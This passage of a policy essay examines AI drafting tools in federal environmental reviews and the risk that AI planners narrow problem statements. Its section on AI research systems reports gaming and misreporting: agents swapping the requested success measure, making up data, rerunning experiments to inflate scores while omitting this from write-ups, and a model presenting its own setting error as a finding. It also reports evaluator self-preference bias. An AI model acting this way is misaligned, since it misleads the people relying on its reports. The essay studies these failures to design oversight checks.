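Federal agencies use language models mostly to search old documents and sort public comments, and some are testing them for drafting. A model may therefore have helped write a review that is already finished when a judge reads the purpose-and-need statement it is built on. Officials say that people still make the decisions, but they have said much less about where the purpose in an AI-assisted draft comes from.

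### The White House plan

In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to make maximum use of technology when they review infrastructure projects. CEQ's *Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025), issued that May, lists ten capabilities that agencies' systems should have, such as common data formats, shared maps and software for tracking each case. CEQ wanted AI to help agencies sort and answer public comments where the law allows it. CEQ mentioned drafting only as a possible later benefit of storing past reviews in machine-readable form, and did not include it among the ten capabilities.

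The plan's "automated project screening" compares a project with maps and fixed rules to help staff decide, for example, whether a categorical exclusion applies. It does not screen alternatives. Another of the ten capabilities could affect the statement of purpose. CEQ wants all the agencies involved in a project to share application data automatically. If the data include the applicant's account of what the project is for, several agencies could start from the same wording.

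In June 2026 the government announced $14 million for AI tools at three agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). The Army Corps of Engineers is building a system to connect the steps of a review, and the Coast Guard is replacing its application system for bridge permits. Only the project at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which funds broadband networks, clearly involves drafting. NTIA already had $2.6 million for a tool that checks whether broadband projects qualify for categorical exclusions (NTIA, 2026). It now also wants AI to draft the parts of an environmental assessment that are "always the same", in the words of Emily Domenech, head of the federal permitting council that awarded the money.

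Domenech did not specify which parts. They could include the purpose statement, since a grant program may well have one purpose for thousands of projects. In that case, a person would write the purpose once and the software would repeat it, which would save time but also copy any unjustified condition into every EA. For instance, if the standard text called for laying fiber instead of providing fast internet service, no review in the program would have to consider a wireless network.

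### From application to draft

The largest government project of this kind is PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Energy Department laboratory in Washington State, has been developing since 2023. It starts from NEPATEC, a collection of past reviews. The first version held 28,000 documents from about 3,000 EIS projects. The second had more than 120,000 when PNNL released it in August 2025, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025). PNNL's *PermitAI* slides now put the collection at 140,000 documents from 60,000 projects, including EAs and categorical exclusions. More than 700 people have tested tools for searching the collection and asking questions about it.

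CommentNEPA, another PermitAI tool, splits letters from the public into separate comments, summarizes them and sorts them into categories. In trials with material from four agencies, PNNL found that the tool generally sorted comments much as experts did and saved them an average of 94 percent of their time. It can process more than 2,500 comments an hour.

CommentNEPA could affect who sees an objection to a project's purpose, even though it doesn't write the purpose statement. For example, a nurse who comments that patients need a clinic more than a county bypass is disputing the bypass's purpose. If the tool's categories include health and traffic but not purpose, the comment might go only to the health specialist.

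Idaho National Laboratory uses an AI tool, AI Scope Assist, to write project descriptions, which come closer to a statement of purpose. According to *Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools* (Nally, Parker and colleagues, 2025), staff upload documents about a planned activity, confirm that the documents contain nothing sensitive, and get a description almost instantly. The laboratory then recommends a level of review to the Energy Department. The tool is for categorical exclusions, which need no purpose-and-need statement, but reviewers also learn from the description what the project is.

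PNNL's drafting tool, WriteNEPA, is meant for full reviews. It creates a skeleton document from a template and fills it in from specified sources. It can then check the draft against authorized sources. According to PNNL's *PermitAI* web page, drafting draws on the applicant's documents and outside data, and the tool supplies citations so experts can verify the text. Experts and agencies make the final decision.

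| Tool | What it receives | What it writes | Where the purpose comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommentNEPA | Public comments | Summaries, sorted by category | It doesn't write one |
| AI Scope Assist | Documents that staff upload | A project description | A categorical exclusion needs none |
| NTIA's planned system | Not specified | Standard passages of an EA | Possibly a standard text |
| WriteNEPA | A template and specified sources | Draft passages of an EA or EIS | Not specified |

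The last row could describe at least three different arrangements. An official could write the purpose and enter it in the template, so that the model has to work within it. The model could instead extract a purpose from the application, and the wording would then be mostly the applicant's. Or an official could give the model only evidence of the need, such as flood records, and let it propose a purpose. PNNL's general assurance that experts review the draft applies to all three, but the experts' job would differ in each.

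### A test of AI drafting

The most detailed test so far is *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues), which PNNL designed with OpenAI. It tested coding agents on writing sections of an EIS. These programs, which software developers use to write code, let a language model plan a task, open files, search the web and revise its own work.

Nineteen experts experienced in drafting EISs prepared 102 cases from published EISs. For each case, an expert described the proposed action, listed the source documents, specified what the section should contain, and wrote a rubric for scoring drafts from 1 to 5 against the published section. The AI agents worked without human help and typically finished a draft in about 8 to 14 minutes.

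Each agent wrote five drafts per case, and three language models graded every draft five times. Experts then graded drafts for 25 of the cases.

| Agent | Overall score from AI judges | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall score from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.54 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 3.27 | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.90 | 3.43 |

All three agents wrote more clearly than accurately. They did much better than the same language models without an agent's tools, which scored between 2.2 and 2.4 overall. The experts sometimes judged Claude Code's text at least as good as the published version, but often found it too long. Gemini CLI tended to misplace data, cite sources incorrectly and use generic phrases. Fixing some of Codex CLI's drafts would take more work than writing the section from scratch.

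The experts' scores are probably a little generous, because the experts saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated highest of each agent's five. But all three agents used models from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. PNNL's slides give a potential saving of one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time, which is far less than the saving on comments.

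### The score that is missing

Only three of the 102 cases were purpose-and-need statements, and one was a section on alternatives. Acharya and colleagues chose few of these sections because they "rely heavily on agency and applicant input". That suggests the researchers saw the purpose largely as something people supply, but the agents still had to draft the three statements.

The paper gives no separate scores for these four cases. It reports that agents did as well or better on the 17 cases that experts considered hardest for a human drafter, which include purpose statements and alternatives. But at most four of the 17 were of those kinds, and most of the others concerned complicated environmental effects, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents write purpose statements.

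Separate scores would not have helped much, because the graders compared each draft with what the agency had published. Suppose the Corps's single-source EIS for the Sugar Creek dam were one of the cases. An agent that considered only single sources would match the published text, while one that added separate supplies might lose points, even though the Seventh Circuit wanted them studied. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not fully capture whether a draft would stand up in court.

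Other tests focus on reading and sorting. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tests models on questions about EISs. *NEPABench* (Acharya, Meyur and colleagues, 2026) has nine tasks, including processing comments and extracting data from documents. No published test appears to score whether an AI-written purpose is too narrow or whether a plausible alternative is missing.

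### False citations and accurate ones

The best-known fault in AI-written documents is invented sources. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services published a report on children's health that cited papers that did not exist. Tuquero (2025) recounts in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* that experts called this a hallmark of AI. The department replaced the false citations with sources that supported its findings, and reworded some findings. The report was not a NEPA review, and there seems to be no reliable account of a similar case in one.

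Practitioners still worry about using AI in these reviews. At the 2025 workshop that Nally and colleagues describe, participants wanted people to validate any AI-generated text that an agency relies on, and asked who would be responsible for mistakes. Some feared that automation would leave agencies without the staff who could judge a tool's output. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warns in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* that opponents of a project may use an agency's reliance on AI to challenge its decision. Domenech told Bloomberg Government that she does not fear such lawsuits, because AI is not replacing the officials who authorize permits.

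Checking citations catches invented sources but does little to reveal that a purpose statement is too narrow. Suppose a tool fills in a template from the county's application, writes that the purpose is to build a bypass on higher ground, and cites the page. An expert who checks the page will find the citation correct. Every statement in the draft will be true, but the draft will leave out the raised road and the clinic.

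This risk is inferred from how the tools work, not from a study of them. It is greatest if the model takes the purpose from the application. If an official writes the purpose first, the model cannot introduce the applicant's framing into it, although the official still might.

Past reviews could have a similar effect. A collection like NEPATEC contains the purposes that agencies adopted, and courts have reviewed hardly any of them. A model that learned from these purposes, or looked up the closest match, would tend to repeat common wording whether or not it was sound. If many highway reviews state their purpose as increasing capacity, which Colorado allows, a model might suggest that purpose for any congested corridor, and an experienced reviewer might not question such a familiar phrase.

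People also copy applicants, as BLM did at Eagle Mountain without software. The Coast Guard wants a new system partly because its staff spend so much time pasting text from applicants' forms. AI might make the problem easier to spot. An official could ask a search tool which alternatives other agencies studied when floods cut off a rural road, and find options the county never mentioned, such as a raised road or a clinic.

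A fairly simple experiment could show how large the risk is. Researchers could give a model only the evidence of need and ask for a purpose and a list of alternatives, then add the application, repeat the request, and see which alternatives disappear. *Simmons* and the Mendenhall case would be good test cases because in each, a court identified the condition that the agency had failed to justify. The researchers would have to change the names and details, because a model may have learned the courts' rulings in training.

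## What changes when an AI planner also writes the problem statement?

When an official writes the purpose statement before a drafting tool sees it, the tool works within the official's account of the problem. People often give an AI system much less. They describe a nuisance in a sentence or two, and the system works out what would count as solving it, proposes plans and asks for approval. Its definition of a solution can exclude rival plans, much as a purpose statement drafted by an applicant can.

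The NEPA cases concern agencies and applicants, so applying them to AI planners is an inference. Research on AI supports some parts of that inference better than others.

### A planner, an evaluator and an approver

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, has proposed an "open agency" model for using AI on large tasks. Several different AI models receive goals as prompts and produce a variety of plans. Independent evaluators help people choose among the plans, and other systems carry out the chosen one in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. His everyday example is travel planning, where the task ends once the system has made the reservations. Drexler contrasts this model with a single AI agent that has its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out.

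The division of labor should make mistakes less dangerous, because no single system both devises a plan and approves it, and the plans are written out so that others can read them. Drexler adds that the model specifies only roles, so capable AI systems could in principle fill all of them.

The arrangement works only if the goal comes from outside the planner. Suppose a traveler in New York writes, "I have to be in Boston by nine on Tuesday morning." The planners can suggest a flight, a train or a drive the night before. But if one of them first rewrites the request as "book a flight that reaches Boston by Monday night" and passes that on, every planner will suggest flights. The evaluator will rank them by price and reliability, and the traveler will approve the best one. Trains and driving will never be considered, even though each step was done properly.

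Using more planners would not help, because they would all start from the same problem statement. An independent evaluator would not help either if it is told to score plans against that statement, because it would give the train a lower score for not being a flight. In the set model, the planner has chosen *P*, and everyone else is limited to *S(P)*.

Drexler does not discuss a planner that writes its own prompt, so this weakness is an inference from his model and the NEPA cases. He does say that AI models would routinely produce many plans and that most would be thrown away. Whoever writes the problem statement has a large influence on which plans are thrown away.

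### An offer the approver can only accept or refuse

An older model from political economy shows how much a proposer can gain when the approver can only say yes or no. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models officials, such as school superintendents, who put a budget to local voters. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level usually set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass, perhaps because they sincerely believe in the service. Only the official can make a proposal, so voters can't hold out for the amount they would like best.

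A version with a single approver needs only three numbers, which are invented here. The status quo is 0, the approver's ideal is 4 and the proposer's ideal is 10. Assume that the approver judges any outcome by its distance from 4. The status quo is 4 away, so the approver will accept a proposal *x* if

|*x* − 4| ≤ |0 − 4|, which means any *x* from 0 to 8.

The proposer therefore offers 8, which leaves the approver exactly as well off as before. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so the proposal passes and moves the outcome most of the way to the proposer's ideal.

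In general, if the approver's ideal is *a* and the status quo *q* lies below it, the highest acceptable proposal is 2*a* − *q*. A status quo of 2 would lower the limit from 8 to 6. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern for groups of voters. In their example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one. They noted that under a standard cost-benefit analysis, the recommended size of the new bridge wouldn't depend on the state of the old one, as long as replacing it was worthwhile.

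Two things protect the approver in this model. The law fixes the status quo, so the proposer can't change it, and the approver knows what the outcomes are worth. A proposer that also writes the problem statement can weaken both protections. Romer and Rosenthal do not consider this case, but their model is easy to extend to it.

If the AI planner's problem statement rules out the option at 4, the user may see only a choice between 8 and 0. A voter in a school referendum may know that a smaller budget would be better and still have no way to get it onto the ballot. Someone using an AI planner can usually ask for another plan, but that helps only if they know that something better exists.

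The statement can also make the status quo look like failure. If the approver comes to believe that doing nothing amounts to −2, the highest proposal it will accept rises to 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the proposer gets its ideal.

| What the approver believes and can do | Outcome | Distance from the approver's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 4 |
| Knows about the option at 4 and can ask for it | 4 | 0 |
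| Knows the true status quo but can only accept or refuse | 8 | 4 |
| Thinks the status quo is −2 and can only accept or refuse | 10 | 6 |

The last row is worse than the first because an approver with a false picture of the status quo can agree to something worse than doing nothing. The right to refuse guarantees that the approver will not end up worse off only when that picture is true. The FAA's study of the Toledo hub had a milder version of this flaw, because it counted the jobs Toledo would lose without the hub but not the jobs Fort Wayne would keep.

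Approving plans one at a time does not always help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes a series of offers, each tailored to what the voters have already passed. Under conditions that many realistic settings meet, the proposer ends up with its favorite outcome wherever the series starts, even though the voters see what is happening. A company board whose members disagree could face the same problem if it votes on one AI-drafted plan after another. A single approver with settled preferences is safer, because each new plan has to be at least as good for that person as the one before.

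None of this shows that an AI planner's ideal is 10. If its ideal were 5, it would offer 5, and the approver would do well. The right to refuse matters most when the planner's aims differ from the user's, but it also gives the least protection then.

### What AI systems do with criteria

There seems to be no experiment in which an AI planner writes a problem statement, proposes plans and submits them to a person, while researchers record what the statement left out. The closest evidence comes from AI systems that do research.

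*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented puzzle about sequences of colored shapes. In one experiment, a system had to pick four of 20 test sets, seeing only a random code and the best existing score for each. The systems tended to pick the first few sets on the list or those with high existing scores, which were easier. They also sometimes replaced the measure of success the user had specified. Both occasionally made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the finished paper.

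Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose measures to make their results look better. Some choices changed with the order in which the instructions listed the measures, which looks more like carelessness than strategy. But a user who asked for one measure and got another would have the same problem either way. The systems did favor good results when choosing which experiments to report. Their internal scoring had access to results on the final test data and ranked experiments that did well there higher, even if their earlier results were weak.

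Newer models have shown more awareness of what they were doing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of AI chip time to invent a better training method. Both struggled, then reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 called the reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Adjusted for the extra training time and the reruns, the better of the two methods achieved 15 percent of the improvement in a paper by human researchers.

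In that test, Epoch set the goal and the models gamed the measurement. A different mistake is closer to a faulty problem statement. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had mistaken a limit it had set for a fact about the world, as the Forest Service did when it treated growth at Mendenhall as inevitable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that in a later round that included newer models, none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, so a person would still have to check their work.

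An agent trained with an outside check can write useful criteria for itself. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained an agent that splits a task into parts and hands them to copies of itself. Before a copy starts work, the parent writes a weighted list of success criteria, which it can't change later. The researchers warn that if the agent's criteria and its work were both rewarded for the same result, the two could shift to fit each other, and scores would rise without any real improvement. So they used an outside check on which attempts had succeeded to train the agent to write criteria. The agent beat strong competitors by an average of 5.38 points on one set of tasks and 13.14 on another, and its own criteria made a better training signal than the outside judge's direct scores.

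That is good evidence against a blanket ban on self-written criteria. But the agent wrote criteria only for parts of a task, and the test environment determined whether the whole task had succeeded. A household with a vague complaint has no such environment to check the result. Freezing the criteria prevents an agent from adjusting them to suit its results, which was the worry behind the first Carmel opinion, but it doesn't help if the criteria are too narrow from the start.

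Choosing the right question may also be a separate skill from answering it well. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Would a second AI notice?

An AI evaluator may favor plans that resemble its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 AI judges that marked answers against fixed criteria, some clear enough for a program to check, such as a ban on commas. The study counted how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. Judges could be more than 50 percent more likely to do so when the answer was their own. In the worst case, on coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of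 unrelated models, though 97 percent of its verdicts were correct overall. On the test that included the comma rule, 11 of the 12 judges favored their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

Other researchers think much of the reported bias isn't real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer was better. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a later test in seven languages, compared each judge with human graders and six other AI judges, and still found some bias in most pairs of a judge and a related model.

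For an approver, whether AI models have similar preferences may matter more than whether a judge prefers its own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text in earlier data, but it did find a shared preference for AI-written text. If that is right, switching to a rival company's model as evaluator would not remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

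All these studies are about judging finished text. None tests whether a second model would notice an option that the first left out, so it is plausible but unproven that both would miss the same one.

### How the options on offer affect the choice

People sometimes choose options that an AI system adds. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), participants facing a decision talked to AI-generated versions of their future selves. Some also met a version who had taken a third path suggested by the system. Of that group, 20.0 percent chose the third path, compared with 2.7 percent of a control group. This use of AI was helpful because it widened the choice. The result also suggests that people may seldom choose an option that nobody shows them, although the experiment tested adding an option, not hiding one, and the added option came with a persuasive avatar.

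A prediction can also influence people's choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used versions of a puzzle about two boxes. Taking only one box usually means giving up a sure gain in the hope that a predictor has foreseen that choice and rewarded it. Participants took one box in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 36.6 percent with a human expert's. The AI's prediction had less influence than the human expert's, so an AI planner's problem statement might influence people no more than a consultant's report.

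AI evaluators are open to the same kind of influence. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) altered shopping pages before AI agents saw them, for instance by changing a price or adding a cue favoring one product. The cues worked in most product categories and had an especially strong effect when prices and ratings gave the agents little basis for choosing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents are more easily swayed than people by presentation designed for people. An evaluator that reads the planner's account of the problem may therefore need as much protection from it as the human does.

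### Trying five checks on a household

The court cases suggest several checks for catching a narrow problem statement. None of the decisions requires the checks in this form, and nobody seems to have tested the full set on AI planners. But a small example can show what each would catch.

A couple with a young child rent a two-bedroom apartment for $2,000 a month. Both work from home on the same three days a week and take calls at the same kitchen table. They ask an AI planner how to fix this. The planner writes that the household needs to move to a three-bedroom apartment within 30 minutes of downtown, for no more than $2,800 a month, and that staying would endanger both jobs. It recommends an apartment that rents for $2,700 a month.

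An evaluator could confirm every detail. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday requests, does this kind of checking well. It breaks each request into an average of 7.6 conditions. For a request about renting a home, it recalculates the monthly costs and checks that each rent appears on the property's own listing page, and more than one home can pass. But the recommended apartment would pass such a check even if the couple did not need to move.

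The table shows some other options. All the figures are invented, and the cost of moving is $3,000.

| Option | Extra cost in the first year | Days a week when calls clash | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bedroom apartment at $2,700 | $11,400 | 0 | None |
| Two-bedroom apartment with a study at $2,300 | $6,600 | 0 | Three bedrooms |
| Desk in a shared office for one parent | $3,000 | 0 | Moving, three bedrooms |
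| Going to their workplaces on different days | $0 | 1 | Moving, three bedrooms |
| No change | $0 | 3 | Moving, three bedrooms |

**Someone other than the planner writes the need.** Kirsch and Rippy wanted the need to be kept separate from the purpose, and the Corps must independently judge what an applicant submits. Here the couple might write, "We both have calls three days a week and only one place to take them." That sentence does not mention moving, so the evaluator can ask why the planner did. The couple should also describe what would happen if they changed nothing. They know the calls are annoying but neither job is in danger, so the planner can no longer make the status quo look like −2.

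This check fails if the couple write "we need a bigger place", because the need already contains the solution, as it did when Kirsch and Rippy tried to write a need statement for the Toledo hub. A planner could help by supplying facts and asking what goes wrong in their current apartment, while leaving the answer to them.

**Every criterion has a stated source.** The couple gave the planner the $2,800 limit and the 30-minute commute. The planner added the third bedroom itself, so the couple can see which condition to check, though it isn't necessarily wrong. If they say they want a third bedroom because their child is growing, the condition has a good source and the recommendation may stand.

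A real source may not support the condition it is cited for. The planner could cite the couple's remark that they "need more room to work", but that remark supports a quiet place for calls, not a third bedroom. The forecast at Mendenhall had the same weakness. Under the test from the Maine case, the planner would need another reason for the third bedroom, because two people can take calls without one.

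**The planner logs each excluded option with every condition that excluded it.** In *Simmons*, a judge had to infer the single-source rule from the pattern of rejected options. With a log, the couple could see what they would give up by keeping each condition. For example, the best option that fails only the bedroom condition is the apartment with a study, which is $4,800 cheaper in the first year, so they can decide whether a third bedroom is worth the difference.

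Luo and colleagues provide some direct support for keeping logs. They asked an AI auditor to decide whether a research paper by an AI system had one of several flaws. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as chance. With the system's logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time. They recommend that journals demand these records, but they did not test using them to find excluded options.

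The log should record what the planner does as it works, not a summary written afterwards. In Owen and Bye's test, the repeated runs appeared in the transcripts but were mostly missing from the write-ups. Even a complete log can't list an option that the planner never thought of. An option that fails two conditions is also easy to miss when only one condition is dropped at a time. If the couple drop only the demand for three bedrooms, the shared office still fails because it doesn't involve moving.

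**A second author restates the goal more generally, to see whether the ranking changes.** This adapts the Seventh Circuit's general-goal rule. The second author might write, "Let both parents take calls without disturbing each other." The shared office would then rank first on cost among the options that end the clashes, and the recommended apartment would fall to third. The change shows that the recommendation depends on the conditions about moving and bedrooms, though it does not prove that the couple should stay. If the apartment had still ranked first, the couple could stop worrying about those conditions.

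The second author might also combine partial solutions. Under *Morton*, an agency could not dismiss such solutions just because they were partial. If the parents go to their workplaces on different days, their calls clash only once a week. A shared office at $30 a day could cover that day for about $1,500 a year, half the price of the permanent desk.

Someone has to decide how general the new goal should be, which is the question Thomas raised in *Burlington*. "Improve the family's life" is too broad, because a new career or a dog could satisfy it. A workable rule is to make the goal as general as the written need, but no more so. If an AI model restates the goal, it should see the couple's own words but not the planner's statement or plans, and it should preferably come from a different model family. Otherwise it may just repeat the planner's idea in broader language.

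**If the favored plan fails one of the criteria, someone reviews it.** Suppose the planner rejects a cheap apartment as too far from downtown, at 34 minutes, then recommends a prettier one 36 minutes away. A simple program can catch this error, which also occurred in the Willow case, by comparing the recommendation with the list of criteria. The list has to be frozen, as Lyu and colleagues did with theirs, so that the planner can't edit it after seeing the options.

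This check takes the least effort of the five and probably catches the least. It would not have flagged the planner's original recommendation, which met every one of the planner's conditions. Waiving a condition can also be sensible, since the couple might gladly spend six more minutes on the train for a garden. If so, they should also reconsider the apartment 34 minutes away.

All five checks seem worth an hour or so of the couple's time when a decision costs thousands of dollars and is hard to reverse. For a train ticket, writing the need in their own words would be enough. A company choosing a warehouse or a payroll system could use the same checks, and would have more reason to pay a human to be the second author.

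### Where the analogy fails

A permit applicant has legitimate goals of its own, as Marion did in wanting a lake, and much of the case law is about how much weight to give them. An AI planner should serve its user's goals, so the reasons for weighing an applicant's goals do not apply to it. The reasons for courts to defer to agencies do not apply either, because a planner has no legal authority over a household. The couple can reject the purpose statement it writes simply because they don't like it.

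The user, on the other hand, may define the problem as narrowly as they like. If the couple ask for a three-bedroom apartment, a planner that keeps suggesting shared offices is unhelpful. NEPA exists partly to protect people who had no part in writing the proposal, and a household's decision may not affect anyone like that. A company's plan to close a plant is closer to the NEPA cases because it affects others.

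Because the planner lacks legitimate goals, the Romer-Rosenthal model may also describe its motives poorly. The proposer in that model wants more spending, while the systems that Luo and colleagues tested often seemed to have no particular preference and just took the first items on a list. The set model fits such cases better because a condition removes the same options whether the planner added it out of habit, carelessness or self-interest. But a planner run by a company with something to sell, such as a rental site that earns a fee on each lease, could behave much more like the proposer who wants 10.

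In court, an agency also faces opponents who look for options it left out. Marion's landowners named the Rend Lake pipeline, and Burlington's critics named Fort Wayne. Both groups had strong reasons to look and a written record to search. Most users of an AI planner have no such opponent; a couple making a decision about their apartment, for example, is unlikely to be sued over it. Unless someone takes on the opponent's job, a missing option may never come up. The planner's record could be better than an agency's, since software can log its steps automatically, but it is of little use if nobody reads it.

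An AI planner can usually consider alternatives with less time and effort than an agency can. Courts let agencies limit their alternatives partly because each one can take months to study. In a minute, an AI model can list 50 ways to find a quiet place for calls, so a planner has a weaker excuse for offering three versions of the same idea. Comparing the options still takes time when it involves visiting apartments or surveying wetlands, and a person can read only so many of them. A planner could reasonably list many options briefly and compare a few in depth, much as agencies do.

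Alternatives that are easy to generate are not necessarily varied, though. Fifty suggestions from one model may all rest on the assumption that the couple should move, and so may those from a second model trained on similar text. An agency's mistake about a dam affects one river valley, but a popular planner that tends to recommend bigger apartments could give the same advice to thousands of households, none of which would have reason to suspect a pattern. The company that runs the planner could find the pattern by comparing its logs to see, for example, how often a complaint about noise led to a plan that did not involve moving.
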